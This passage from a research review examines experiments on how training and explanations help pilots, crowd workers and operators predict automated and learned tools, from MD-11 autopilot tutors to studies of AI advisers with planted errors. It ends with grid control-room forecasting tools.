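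*Training Managed Descent Modes*, from Hutchins's research group, applies the criticism to one airline's Airbus course. It quotes a pilot who was too high in a managed descent and asked for more speed to come down faster. The engines spooled up, the rate of descent stayed the same, and the pilot wondered why. A pilot who knew that the autopilot uses pitch to hold the computed path in that mode could have predicted that the extra speed would have to come from thrust.

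The researchers went through the course line by line, listing each concept and its links to others. Together, the materials contained a fairly complete set of concepts but scattered them across documents in an order that made them hard to assemble. The computer-based lesson on managed descent was the worst. Its third slide described a descent towards Cairo using a type of approach that pilots on this airline's routes would almost never fly. By the fourth slide, the aircraft had flown past its descent point, although the lesson had not yet explained how a normal descent works.

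The redesigned lesson first explains how the computer calculates the path, then how the aircraft follows it, and finally the exceptions. It adds no new concepts. The designers hoped the new order would reduce mode surprises, but they reported no test of it. Their analysis does show that a course can cover the automation's logic without explaining it.

### The 289 rules of the MD-11

Software engineers can describe the logic more exactly. Lance Sherry of the avionics maker Honeywell and his colleagues identified 289 rules in the software that guides the MD-11's automated vertical mode. These rules select which targets the aircraft follows and whether pitch or thrust controls its speed. Feary and colleagues, including Sherry, argued that the cockpit hid this choice from pilots. The flight mode annunciator showed how the autopilot was controlling the aircraft but not which manoeuvre it was carrying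 out. The labels PITCH and IDLE, shown together, could stand for more than three behaviours.

Two of those behaviours occur when the aircraft is above its most efficient descent path. In a late descent, the aircraft has stayed high past the planned descent point, perhaps because air traffic control required it. The software then sets a speed about 10 knots below the aircraft's limit to regain the path as quickly as possible. In a descent overspeed, the computer has calculated a path too steep for the planned speed. The software holds that speed and waits for the path to flatten out. In both cases the engines idle and pitch controls the speed. In the team's example, the annunciator differed only in the speed target, 355 knots in the late descent and 340 in the overspeed. A pilot who couldn't tell the two apart might not expect the aircraft to accelerate in a late descent, or realise that it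 was more likely to miss an altitude restriction.

The team grouped the rules into eight such behaviours and wrote a computer tutor to teach them. The lesson on late descent explains when the behaviour begins and how to recognise it on the annunciator. The pilot then chooses the familiar kind of descent it most resembles, which is a level change descent flown at the higher speed. If the pilot chooses wrongly, the tutor explains the mistake and lets the pilot try again. The team also built a new annunciator that replaced the pitch and thrust labels with the behaviour's name, such as LATE DESCENT.

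Twenty-seven pilots took part, 25 of them from FedEx. All had at least a year's experience on the MD-11. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups of nine. The baseline group had no lessons and flew a simulator with the existing annunciator. The tutor group used the same annunciator but had spent one and a half to two hours with the tutor on a laptop the night before. The display group took the same lessons, illustrated with the new annunciator, and then flew with it.

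The experimenter stopped the simulated flight from Portland to Seattle eight times to question the pilots. Pilots used sliding strips printed with speeds, altitudes and mode names to build the annunciator display they expected next. They also answered written questions about the aircraft's targets and behaviour at that moment and after the next event.

| Test | Baseline | Tutor | Tutor and new display |
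|---|---|---|---|
| Construct the next display | 79% | 86% | 91% |
| Describe the current situation | 65% | 70% | 80% |
| Describe the next situation, as published | 79% | 77% | 83% |
| Describe the next situation, recalculated | 61% | 77% | 84% |

The display group scored significantly better than the baseline group in all three tests, but the tutor group did not. Feary and colleagues write in the report's summary that training improved performance, but in their discussion they describe only a trend in the tutor's favour and say it isn't clear how much the training added. With nine pilots in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect, so the tutor result is inconclusive rather than negative.

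The published baseline score for describing the next situation is probably a mistake. It would put the tutor group slightly below the baseline group, which had no lessons, and so contradict the report's statement that the tutor group had higher averages on every measure. The baseline group's scores for each stop average 61 per cent, while the other two groups' averages match their published figures to within about a point. On the recalculated figure, the tutor group was 16 points ahead of the baseline group, its largest lead on any test. Feary and colleagues still found no significant difference between the two groups.

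The groups differed significantly in experience, despite random assignment. The baseline pilots averaged 1,672 hours on the MD-11, the tutor pilots 1,022 and the display pilots 604. If experience on the aircraft helps, the baseline group's extra hours would have hidden some of the tutor's benefit. In the FedEx survey, pilots said surprises became rarer with experience, but in Sarter and Woods's simulator tests, experience had helped little with rarely used rules.

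### What the new display added

The stop during the late descent shows how a lesson can fail to help in flight. Four of the nine tutor pilots identified what the aircraft was doing, compared with five of the nine baseline pilots and eight of the nine display pilots. The tutor had covered late descents the previous evening, but pilots using the old annunciator had to notice the speed target and remember what it implied. The tutor group did much better at two other stops. All nine identified a temporary level-off during the climb, compared with five baseline pilots, and all nine identified an early descent, compared with six. With so many questions and so few pilots, chance could account for some of these differences.

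The new annunciator also made the test easier, as Feary and colleagues acknowledge. A display pilot constructing the next display had to choose one behaviour name, while the others had to choose a speed mode and a pitch mode. The researchers gave the display pilot two points for a correct choice to make the totals comparable. The written questions used the same behaviour names as the new annunciator, so a display pilot could copy the answer about current behaviour from the screen.

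In Feary and colleagues' experiment, pilots who received both the tutor and the new annunciator could describe and predict the automation better than pilots who received neither, despite having roughly a third of the experience on the aircraft. Feary and colleagues concluded that pilots need both, but no group flew with the new annunciator without first using the tutor, so the experiment can't rule out that a clear label alone would have been enough.

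### Tutors for vertical navigation and the autopilot

A tutor from the Georgia Institute of Technology seems to have had more success with less experienced users. Chappell, Crowther and colleagues (1997) designed the tutor, described in *The VNAV Tutor*, to teach the vertical navigation modes and how the panel controls interact with the flight management computer. They reported that it improved both conceptual understanding and practical use among pilots moving to aircraft with sophisticated autoflight systems. Pilots new to such systems have more to learn than pilots with a year of experience, so this doesn't conflict with the MD-11 result.

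A tutor's content can come from how pilots work or from how the software works. The NASA grant that supported the VNAV Tutor also paid for a program that followed a crew's actions and inferred which mode they meant to use and why. Govindaraj and Mitchell, in *Operator Modeling in Commercial Aviation*, suggested that the program's model of how pilots choose modes could supply the knowledge for future tutors. Sherry started instead from how the software works.

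In *Autopilot Tutor*, Sherry, Feary and colleagues described a web-based course derived from the design diagrams and code of a modern autopilot. They defined a behaviour as a permitted combination of five outputs: the pitch mode, the thrust mode, and the targets for altitude, speed and vertical speed. The tutor teaches pilots to identify the autopilot's behaviour from the displays and to choose the control that will produce the one they want. The team argued that because the lessons come from the software, they are accurate even for unusual combinations that an instructor might never have seen.

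The vertical speed wheel that caught out Palmer's captain is one of the controls it covers. On the tutor's simulated panel, the wheel has a label that changes when turning it would cancel the capture instead of adjusting the climb. A real cockpit has no such label. The tutor also draws the capture region, the range of heights in which the autopilot starts to level off. This autopilot follows a curve with an acceleration of 0.03 g, or about 1 foot per second squared. For a climb rate *v* and a constant acceleration *a*, levelling off takes a height of

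*h* = *v*² / (2*a*).

The region is about 145 feet deep for a climb at 1,000 feet per minute and about 575 feet deep at 2,000. Doubling the climb rate makes it four times as deep, so a pilot used to gentle climbs could enter it much sooner than expected.

A workbook presents problems as air traffic control instructions. In one, the aircraft is level at 5,000 feet and the controller clears it to 6,000. The pilot has to choose the right action on the panel and predict the annunciator's labels and the autopilot's behaviour. The tutor corrects mistakes immediately and gradually removes its extra labels until the pilot is working with the displays of a real cockpit. Experts could also explore a table of the complete logic, but novices didn't use it, so the full set of rules was evidently more useful for designing lessons than for teaching pilots directly.

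Sherry and colleagues suggested that pilots could return to the tutor during refresher training or between flights to strengthen rules they rarely use. That would address the gradual loss of knowledge described in Javaux's theory. The researchers planned to compare pilots trained with the tutor against pilots trained with the usual manuals, testing their actions and their predictions. Their paper leaves this comparison to future work, so it provides no evidence of the tutor's effect.

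### From a small aircraft to an airliner

Pilots who have learned principles, not just one machine's buttons, should be able to operate another machine that works the same way. Casner (2003), in *Learning About Cockpit Automation*, tested this at NASA's Ames Research Center by training pilots in a small piston aircraft and then testing them on a jet's automation.

Sixteen commercial pilots from local flight schools were divided at random into two groups of eight. One group read a textbook on cockpit automation, a chapter at a time, and practised on five flights with a GPS navigation computer and an autopilot. The book explained the principles behind the procedures. The control group had no automation training. Both groups then attempted tasks on a desktop simulation of a jet's flight computer and autopilot, without instruction or manuals. If the experimenter had to help with a task, even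 by a gesture, the pilot scored zero for it.

The trained pilots completed 77 per cent of the tasks at the first attempt, compared with 54 per cent for the control group. Casner suspected that labels explained much of the control group's score, since anyone asked to find the index page can press the button marked INDEX. On tasks without such labels, the control group did poorly, while the trained pilots did about as well as they did on labelled tasks.

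The largest gains came on tasks that resembled something in the training course. One was intercepting the planned route, where the aircraft flies a set heading until it meets the route and then turns to follow it. The pilot needs to understand that an armed mode will take over later. Three-quarters of the trained pilots managed this, compared with a quarter of the control group. In an earlier study that Casner cites, slightly under 70 per cent of airline pilots could do it just after a Boeing 737-300 training course. One pilot in Casner's study was stuck for about half a minute, then recited two questions from the textbook, "Where am I going?" and "How am I going to get there?", and solved the problem.

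The training didn't carry over to every task. Pilots had little success with tasks that had no counterpart in the small aircraft, such as setting the jet's initial position. About half also had trouble with a constant-rate descent, even though the procedure was almost identical to one that most had mastered. Once the experimenter gave them the first step, they could generally do the rest. They had the knowledge but did not recall it without a prompt, much like the 737-300 pilots who understood the autothrottle but forgot it during an aborted take-off.

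Casner attributed the success to general principles, because nobody had taught either group the jet's procedures and its controls were quite different. But the trained pilots had also spent five flights programming routes and using an autopilot. They may have learned useful habits from that practice rather than from the book's explanations. He would have needed a third group, making the same flights with a book that contained only the steps, to separate the effects of practice and explanation. His result is good evidence that skill with automation can transfer between aircraft, but weaker evidence that explaining the principles causes the transfer.

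In a second experiment, Casner compared two ways of teaching the same course. Eight pilots who studied the book on their own completed 98 per cent of the tasks on their training flights, against 91 per cent for eight who had individual instruction just before each flight. The aircraft in this experiment had a navigation computer from another manufacturer, with less consistent procedures. The pilots did worse on their first two flights than those in the first experiment but caught up on the third. The comparison between the two experiments is informal because the pilots and aircraft differed, but it suggests that an inconsistent design can increase the training people need.

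### Learning to diagnose a failure

Pilots usually practise failures from a script, so they know in advance what will go wrong. Casner, Geven and Williams reported in 2013 that such practice did not generalise well. Airline pilots coped with emergencies presented in the familiar way, but responded less well when the same emergencies surprised them.

Researchers at Delft University of Technology tested a possible remedy, letting pilots work out for themselves what has failed. They recruited 45 Dutch private and general aviation pilots who could fly on instruments but had not qualified on any airliner. All had the same 15-minute lesson on how the autopilot worked, then two hours of training in a simulator of a light twin-engined aircraft. In each part, they learned to use a mode and then met a failure that affected it.

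In one case, a blockage corrupted the airspeed reading. The autopilot no longer worked properly in the mode that depended on airspeed, but it could still hold an altitude or a vertical speed. To solve the problem, pilots had to infer from the aircraft's behavior which sensor was at fault, then work out which modes didn't need it.

Every pilot flew each training failure twice. Before the first attempt, the control group heard what would fail and how to respond. The other two groups had to work this out themselves, one without help and the other with two hints, such as a question about how they could find their present heading. Everyone heard the solution before the second attempt, so all three groups eventually received the same information.

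The pilots then faced six test flights, four with new failures and two with failures they had practised.

| Training | Failures diagnosed correctly | Median score on knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration with hints | 74% | 7 out of 10 |
| Exploration without hints | 51% | 6 out of 10 |
| Solution given beforehand | 49% | 7 out of 10 |

The pilots who explored with hints were significantly better at diagnosis than either other group. The groups did not differ significantly on the multiple-choice test, which asked, for instance, which instruments depend on the air data computer, so similar test knowledge did not make pilots equally good at applying it in flight. The pilots who explored without hints did about as badly as those who had received the solutions, perhaps because many of them never found the reasoning the exercise was meant to teach.

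The benefit extended to failures the pilots had not seen before. Overall, they diagnosed these about as well as practised ones, although they found them more surprising and more effortful. Instructors would hope for this result, since no course can rehearse every failure.

The test came immediately after the training, so it is uncertain how long the benefit would last. Two hours was also too little for some pilots, who struggled with the modes even before anything failed. Diagnosis is only part of handling a failure, and the published times for solving the problems can't show which of the two exploring groups was faster, because they label the groups inconsistently. To test pilots' understanding, the researchers told them to use the highest level of automation that still worked, but in a real emergency an airline might well prefer them to turn more of it off.

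### Which content helped

The experiments differ in what they changed, and this limits what each can say about the content of a course.

| Experiment | What set the groups apart | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Kieras and Bovair | A diagram of connections, with the same lessons in procedures | Knowing the connections helped people infer and remember steps |
| Feary and colleagues | Lessons on rules and goals, and for one group a new display | The lessons and display together helped, but the effect of the lessons alone is uncertain |
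| Casner | A textbook and five practice flights | The whole course transferred to a jet, but practice may explain it |
| Delft experiment | Finding the fault with hints, with the same facts for everyone | Guided practice in diagnosis helped pilots use what they knew |

Knowledge of connections has the best support. Kieras and Bovair gave everyone the same lessons in procedures but varied what else they knew, and the people who knew the connections did better. The Delft pilots all learned which sensors the modes depended on, so that experiment can't show that the knowledge itself helped. It does suggest that such facts are of limited use until people have practised reasoning from them. Even if the Amsterdam crew had known which altimeter the autothrottle used, they would still have had to relate that fact to what was happening while they flew the approach.

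The evidence for teaching the goals of a mode is less direct. Pilots who saw the name of each behaviour on the MD-11's new display made better predictions, but they could also read some of the answers from it. Lessons on the detailed rules, which nobody can extract from a learned tool, have the weakest experimental support. Feary and colleagues found gains too uncertain to separate from chance, and Sherry and colleagues had not yet run their test. The VNAV Tutor's results suggest that the rules may still be worth teaching, particularly to pilots new to the aircraft.

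These experiments measured whether people could carry out tasks, predict a display or name a fault, mostly within a day of the last lesson. None counted automation surprises in airline service. The longest follow-up, Kieras and Bovair's, was after a week, whereas Javaux's theory concerns knowledge that fades over months of ordinary flying.

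## Experiments on predicting what a learned model will do

A learned tool has no written rules like those behind the cockpit lessons, so an instructor preparing operators to use it would have to work from past cases, counts of where the tool fails, and perhaps post-hoc explanations. Computer scientists have tested whether people can build a usable mental model from such material. Most participants were crowd workers, who do short paid tasks online.

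The experiments measure two different abilities: predicting what a tool will output and predicting when its output will be wrong. A grid operator who could only predict the output would anticipate the advisory tool's recommendation but might accept a bad one. If the operator could only predict errors, they would know when to reject a recommendation but would still be surprised by a sound one to open a breaker 80 kilometres away.

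### Learning a tool's errors by trial

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used a game to test whether people could learn when an adviser was wrong. Objects moved along an assembly line, and the worker had to say whether each one was defective. An AI adviser called Marvin recommended an answer. The worker could accept it, or press a button that computed the right answer. Accepting a correct recommendation paid 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and using the button paid nothing. If Marvin is right with probability *p*, accepting is worth on average

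4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 16 cents,

so it pays only when Marvin is right more than 80 per cent of the time. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, which meant that skill at judging objects was no use. Workers could earn money only by learning where Marvin went wrong.

Marvin stood in for a learned model, but the researchers set the pattern of its errors, which let them vary how complicated the pattern was and how reliably it held. In one version, Marvin was wrong about every small circle and right about everything else. The researchers hired 25 workers for each version.

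On average, workers came closer to the best possible play as the game went on. For example, one worker had a Marvin that failed on small circles. After losing money on a small red circle, the worker began to override Marvin on small red circles, but learned to override it on small blue ones only after several more losses. The worker then made another mistake on a red one before starting to treat all small circles alike. Most of the wrong decisions came before round 45. By the end, the worker could tell when Marvin would fail without knowing why, which was enough to play the game well.

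Scores fell when Marvin failed on two kinds of object, such as red squares and small circles, instead of one. They also generally fell when objects had more visible features, because there were more possible patterns to consider. The effect of irregular errors depended on where they occurred. In the table, the "error group" is the kind of object Marvin usually failed on, and the average values are calculated from the payments.

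| Marvin's error rate in the error group | Error rate elsewhere | Average value of accepting elsewhere | Share of workers choosing the best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 0% | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 70% | 0% | 4 cents | Rose towards 100% |
| 85% | 15% | 1 cent | Stayed near 50% |

Workers could cope when the adviser was sometimes right in cases where they expected an error, but they barely improved when it also made occasional mistakes in cases they had learned to trust. The payments may explain part of that small improvement. In the last version, accepting advice outside the error group gained only a cent on average, and about one acceptance in seven cost 16 cents. A worker who had learned the pattern but disliked losses might have pressed the button every time instead of accepting.

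The researchers also discarded the lowest-scoring quarter of the workers to remove people who weren't trying. That probably also removed some workers who tried but couldn't find the pattern, so the results may overstate how well people learn.

Errors that are regular for the model can also look random to a user because, as Bansal and colleagues point out, two cases may differ in ways the model can detect and the person can't. The workers in the Marvin experiment could see every feature that mattered to the error pattern, but a grid operator might not. The hypothetical grid advisory takes in the state estimator's whole output, while the operator may be thinking about one overloaded line and a few neighbours. If the advisory always failed under the same combination of distant voltages, its errors would look random to that operator, as in the last row of the table.

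A game study in *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) suggests that people who know an AI's weakness can prevent failures as well as reject bad advice. The experimenters planted failures in an AI that fought alongside the player. In one, the AI moved towards the enemy without attacking if an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Players who understood a failure like this chose better when to use the AI. They could also prevent this one by using their own units to draw enemies out of that corner. The paper argues that a simpler and more consistent AI may therefore make a better partner than a more capable one.

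*Mental Models of AI Agents in a Cooperative Game Setting (Extended Abstract)*, an online study of a word game, found that people who won more often had better estimates of their AI partner's abilities. Those estimates may have helped them win, but winning also lets a player see more of what the partner can do, and skilled players may simply be good at both winning and judging their partner. Bansal and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the error patterns themselves. Few researchers seem to have followed up on that comparison. *Navigating AI Errors*, a conference paper from July 2026, still describes prior research comparing patterns of AI errors as scarce.

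### When an update moves the errors

A user who has learned where a tool fails may have to start again when developers update it. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019) argues that an update should remain compatible with what users have come to expect. The measure, as Bansal and colleagues describe it, is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right:

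compatibility = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version got right).

Suppose the old version is right in 90 cases out of 100, and an experienced operator knows which ten to handle by hand. The new version corrects eight of those ten but gets five others wrong, so it makes seven errors instead of ten. It is still right in 85 of the 90 cases the old version got right, which gives a compatibility of 94 per cent. An operator who keeps the old habits will handle eight cases by hand unnecessarily and accept all five new errors, whereas no errors got past the operator before.

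The numbers are invented, but related experiments by Bansal's group also found that a more accurate update could make the human and the AI perform worse together. Developers can reduce the problem by penalising new errors during training, though this may make the model less accurate. Otherwise, before each release, somebody would have to compare the two versions so that instructors could teach the cases that had changed.

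### Showing people the formula

Some learned models are simple enough to show users in full. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether showing them helps, in four experiments with 3,800 crowd workers. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For example, each bathroom added $350,000 to the price and each square foot added $1,000.

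In the first experiment, some participants saw these weights and others saw only the model's predictions. The model used either two features or eight, which made four groups. All four saw the same apartments and predictions, so only the presentation of the model differed. A fifth group had no model. After ten practice apartments, participants guessed what the model would predict for each of twelve new ones, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves.

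People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions. People who saw all eight weights were the worst, behind even those who saw none. The researchers had not planned the second comparison, but they got the same result when they repeated the experiment with lower prices. A full account of how a model works can apparently be harder to use than a few of its past predictions.

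People who saw a two-feature model with its weights did not follow its estimates for ordinary apartments more closely than people who saw an eight-feature model without its weights. Both groups would have done better to follow their model more closely, because its estimates were more accurate than theirs.

The last two apartments tested whether people could catch a mistake by the model. One was an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model could not account for this strange layout, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to its price estimate. Participants who had seen the model's weights knew its logic better than those who had not, but they were worse at correcting the error and stayed closer to the inflated estimate.

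Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues proposed two reasons. A screen full of weights may have distracted people from the odd layout. Participants may also have anchored, meaning they stayed close to a number they had just seen, because their own guess of the model's prediction was in front of them when they gave their final estimate. Those who knew the weights had correctly guessed a high prediction. Those who did not know them had apparently assumed, wrongly, that the model would allow for the layout, so they had guessed lower and had a lower number to start from.

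In the third experiment, participants estimated every price before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared, which fits both explanations. To separate the two, the fourth experiment did not ask participants to guess the model's prediction. People who saw the weights still corrected the mistakes less, so anchoring on that guess can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The warning improved estimates overall, and among participants who received it, there was no significant difference between those who saw the weights and those who did not.

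The warning pointed out something strange about the apartment, which people could then weigh for themselves, but gave no information about the model. Similarly, cockpit simulator studies found that pilots often had the relevant knowledge or display but did not use it at the right moment.

The weights were still useful to the researchers, who read them, saw that the model would overvalue bathrooms, and designed the strange apartments around that flaw. Knowing a model's logic may therefore help an analyst with time to look for failures more than it helps a person who sees it on a screen while making the decision. But these participants received a flat fee however accurate they were, so they had little reason to study the weights, and an operator responsible for the grid would have more.

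### Explaining a more complicated model

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether post-hoc explanations help people predict a neural network's output. One network classified movie reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from personal records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

The participants were 32 undergraduates with some training in computing or statistics. In the first kind of test, they studied 16 examples with the model's answers and predicted its answers on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the new cases again. In the second kind, they saw a case and the model's answer, then predicted the model's answer to an edited version of the case. This closely resembles an operator's task of predicting what the advisory will recommend when the evening load arrives.

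Earlier tests often let people predict a model's output correctly without understanding the model. Some showed an explanation of the same case the person had to predict, which could reveal the answer. In others, people could do well by working out the correct label, because the model was usually right. Hase and Bansal explained other cases, or different versions of the test cases, and tested people on a balanced mix of cases the model got right and wrong.

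The experiment compared five methods. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's behaviour around one case and lists the most influential features. Anchor finds a short rule under which the network nearly always gives the same answer. The prototype method uses a network that compares each case with stored examples and shows the closest one. The decision boundary method shows a small set of edits that would change the answer, and the composite method combines the other four. The table gives the percentage-point change in people's accuracy after they saw the explanations. The last two columns regroup the same responses by type of test.

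| | Movie reviews | Income records | New cases | Edited cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two figures in bold were statistically significant, and they are weak evidence. With 20 comparisons at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance would produce about one significant result on average even if no method worked. The experiment also had no group that saw the examples twice without explanations, so some of the gains may come from the second look. Only about four people took each version of the test, and the uncertainty on most figures is around ten points either way, so the experiment may also have missed useful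 effects.

Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. After 16 examples, people's starting accuracy was somewhat higher than that, but far too low to rely on. Their ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped with edited cases. An instructor who asked operators whether an explanation was helpful would therefore learn little about whether they could now predict the tool.

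### Choosing what a trainee sees

If examples are the main teaching material, it matters which ones a trainee sees. Suppose a tool misbehaves in a condition present in 2 per cent of scenarios, and a trainee practises on 40 scenarios picked at random. The chance of never meeting the condition is

(1 − 0.02)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.45,

or 45 per cent. To bring it below 5 per cent, the trainee would need 149 scenarios.

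A trainee may need to meet the condition more than once to find the pattern, since the worker who faced Marvin needed several losses to find it. The chance of meeting the condition at least twice in 40 scenarios is only 19 per cent. If the tool misbehaves in just 70 per cent of the scenarios where the condition holds, the chance of never seeing it misbehave rises to 57 per cent. Random practice can leave a diligent trainee confident in a tool with a known fault. A developer who can run thousands of simulations will almost certainly encounter the fault, and could then include three or four examples in the course.

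Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, developed a method for choosing such examples. They assume that people judge a new case by recalling similar ones. A person who has learned from example *i* applies its lesson to a new case *z* if the similarity between the two, *K*(*z*, *zᵢ*), exceeds a threshold *γᵢ*. If several lessons apply, the person takes a vote weighted by similarity. If none applies, the person falls back on the habit they had before the course.

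A program can then simulate a trainee who has learned a set of lessons *D* and add up the losses *L*(*D*) that the trainee and the AI would incur together over many known cases. It starts with no lessons, and at each step adds the example and threshold that minimise

*L*(*D* ∪ {(*zᵢ*, *γᵢ*)}).

The designer can set a minimum share of cases in each group that must call for the same decision, either trusting the AI or ignoring it. A low minimum makes a lesson cover more cases, but more of them may be exceptions.

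Mozannar and colleagues tested lessons that teach people when to trust an AI. The trainee answers an example, then sees how they and the AI did. The screen describes the group of similar cases, and the trainee writes a rule for when to trust the AI in that group. The participants were crowd workers who answered questions about written passages with an AI's help. Around half of those who took the lessons correctly identified where the AI went wrong, and their performance improved.

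The other half did not learn the lesson, although the researchers had selected the examples to make it as clear as possible. The improvement among the successful half is also hard to interpret, because they may have been more careful or better readers and might have outperformed the rest even without the lessons. It would be fairer to compare everyone who took the lessons with everyone who did not.

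Choosing examples this way requires a set of cases for which it is known whether the AI was right and how often a person would be right alone. For a grid advisory, a power-flow program could check many simulated recommendations, but estimating how well operators would do alone would be harder. The selection method would also need a measure of similarity that matches the operators' own. If it groups scenarios by small differences in voltage that operators do not notice, they won't recognise the next case as one of the group.

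A simpler approach is to tell users how the AI performs on particular groups of cases. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (2023) proposes that developers find this out through testing and write it up as "behavior descriptions". For the advisory, one might read, "Recommendations are often wrong when two lines into the same substation are out of service." This is simple behavioural knowledge, and writing it doesn't require understanding the model's weights. Mozannar and colleagues object that writing such guidelines takes experts and that no standard method exists. They suggest that the rules trainees write during their lessons could serve as a first draft.

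A general warning about accuracy is easier to write, but its effect seems to fade. Mozannar and colleagues review research by Yin and colleagues in which telling people how accurate an AI was affected their trust at first, but the effect shrank quickly once they saw the AI at work. Mozannar and colleagues also describe a study by Chandrasekaran and colleagues in which just seven hand-picked examples helped crowd workers detect the failures of an AI that answered questions about images. Whoever picked the examples had to know those failures already.

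### Better understanding and more accepted mistakes

More recently, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested directly whether people who understand an AI oversee it better. In their experiment, reported in *From Use to Oversight*, 48 people wrote a cover letter for a job application using a writing assistant based on a large language model. Each time a participant asked for help, the assistant offered up to five ways to continue the text. The researchers deliberately included a grammar or spelling mistake in two of every five suggestions.

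Half the participants watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how the assistant worked, including how the language model generates suggestions, how the program filters them, and how the text already written affects them. Participants did learn from the longer video. For instance, 79 per cent of those who saw it knew that the program filtered the suggestions, compared with 21 per cent of the others.

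The better-informed group wrote letters with more errors per word, as counted by the grammar checker Grammarly, although the researchers had expected that group to catch more mistakes. Of the suggestions the group accepted, 22.6 per cent contained a planted mistake, compared with 14.6 per cent in the other group. The better-informed group also tended to rate the assistant as easier to use. Rismani and colleagues cautiously suggest that learning how the assistant worked made people trust it too much.

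Both groups still checked the suggestions to some extent. If people had ignored errors when choosing, about 40 per cent of the suggestions they accepted would have contained one. The difference between the groups' acceptance rates could be due to chance (*p* = 0.084), although the groups did differ significantly in accepted errors per word of the letter. These analyses were exploratory and not corrected for multiple comparisons.

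Language may also explain the difference, since only 42 per cent of the better-informed group were native speakers of English, compared with 67 per cent of the others. Rismani and colleagues found no significant effect of native language on the acceptance of planted mistakes, but they do not report the same check for errors in the finished letters. In their pilot study, unlike the main one, participants who knew how the assistant worked did better, accepting faulty suggestions half as often as those who did not. The pilot had only eight participants, so it is weak evidence, but it is a reason to wait for a repeat before concluding that explanations do harm.

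For training, what the video taught matters more than the direction of the result. Knowing that a program filters a language model's suggestions does not help people spot a misspelled word. Neither group learned that two suggestions in five would be faulty, or what the faults would look like, so neither had useful behavioural knowledge of the failures. Rismani and colleagues contrast their result with research on adaptive cruise control, in which drivers who understood the system's operating logic were better able to override unsafe behaviour than those who knew only how to work the controls. The drivers who understood the logic could use it to tell when the system would fail.

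The experiments with the writing assistant, the apartment model and the explained networks give little support to the idea that explaining a learned model is enough to make people better at catching its errors. People who saw the apartment model's two weights predicted it better but still missed its mistakes. Telling or showing people the circumstances in which a tool fails has had more promising results, but there is little evidence that this helps trainees as a group, and not just those who learn the course's lessons.

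### From crowd workers to professional operators

These results from crowd workers could be too pessimistic about system operators. Operators know the network and may notice an unusual situation without a warning. They would also have months to learn where an advisory goes wrong, as Hutchins's A320 pilots had with their automation, whereas most of these participants spent an hour or less with a tool.

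Expertise might also make complicated error patterns easier to remember. A crowd worker has to remember "small and circular" as two separate features, whereas an operator might recognise a particular combination of flows, outages and generation as a single familiar, named condition, such as heavy evening imports. This would help only if the tool's errors occur under conditions that operators recognise, and nothing in the way a neural network learns ensures that they will.

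In other respects the experiments were easier than control-room work. Marvin's workers found out after every decision whether they had been right, but an operator who rejects a recommendation may never learn what would have happened unless someone later runs the case through a power-flow program. Errors were also common in the experiments. Two in five of the writing assistant's suggestions were faulty, and a utility would be unlikely to install an advisory tool that failed nearly that often. Rare failures give operators less practice at catching them and more reason to stop looking, which is the situation the complacency theory describes.

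Professional knowledge can also mislead. The participants who couldn't see the apartment model's weights assumed that it would account for a strange layout, as a sensible person would. An experienced operator has more assumptions of this kind, and might think the advisory accounts for a storm forecast or a crew working on a line when neither is among its inputs.

The closest test in aviation comes from MAHALO, a European research project. In its simulations, air traffic controllers received machine-learned advisories on how to separate aircraft whose paths conflicted. The researchers varied how transparent the advisories were and how closely they resembled the controllers' own solutions.

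The resemblance matters for prediction because a controller can anticipate such an advisory without a model of the tool, by asking, "What would I do?" That shortcut would work until the tool departed from the controller's habits, which is when a surprise is most likely. The resemblance would also limit the tool's value, since an advisory that only repeats what the controller would have done offers no better solution. Transparency could help when the tool and the controller differ, if it lets the controller anticipate the next advisory as well as understand the current one.

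Whether controllers accept an advisory does not show whether they could have predicted it. To test their mental models, an experimenter could use Feary and colleagues' method from the MD-11 and ask controllers to predict each advisory just before it appears, including some for conflicts that the tool and the controller solve differently.

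## What grid control rooms document and teach

The learned tools that grid companies already use mostly make forecasts, and few if any recommend which breaker a system operator should open. Most of the evidence from the grid is therefore in planning papers, training rules and accounts of trials. These show what companies plan to use and what they must teach, but not how well operators understand their tools.

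### Forecasts in use, advice on trial

ERCOT, which manages about 90 per cent of Texas's electricity load, had two learned forecasting tools in service when it published *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). One predicts how much energy the grid's batteries hold, and the other predicts demand from large flexible loads, which are big consumers that can vary their use. Both update every hour and forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. ERCOT describes them as web-based tools for analysing market issues, so it isn't clear how much the operators on shift rely on them.

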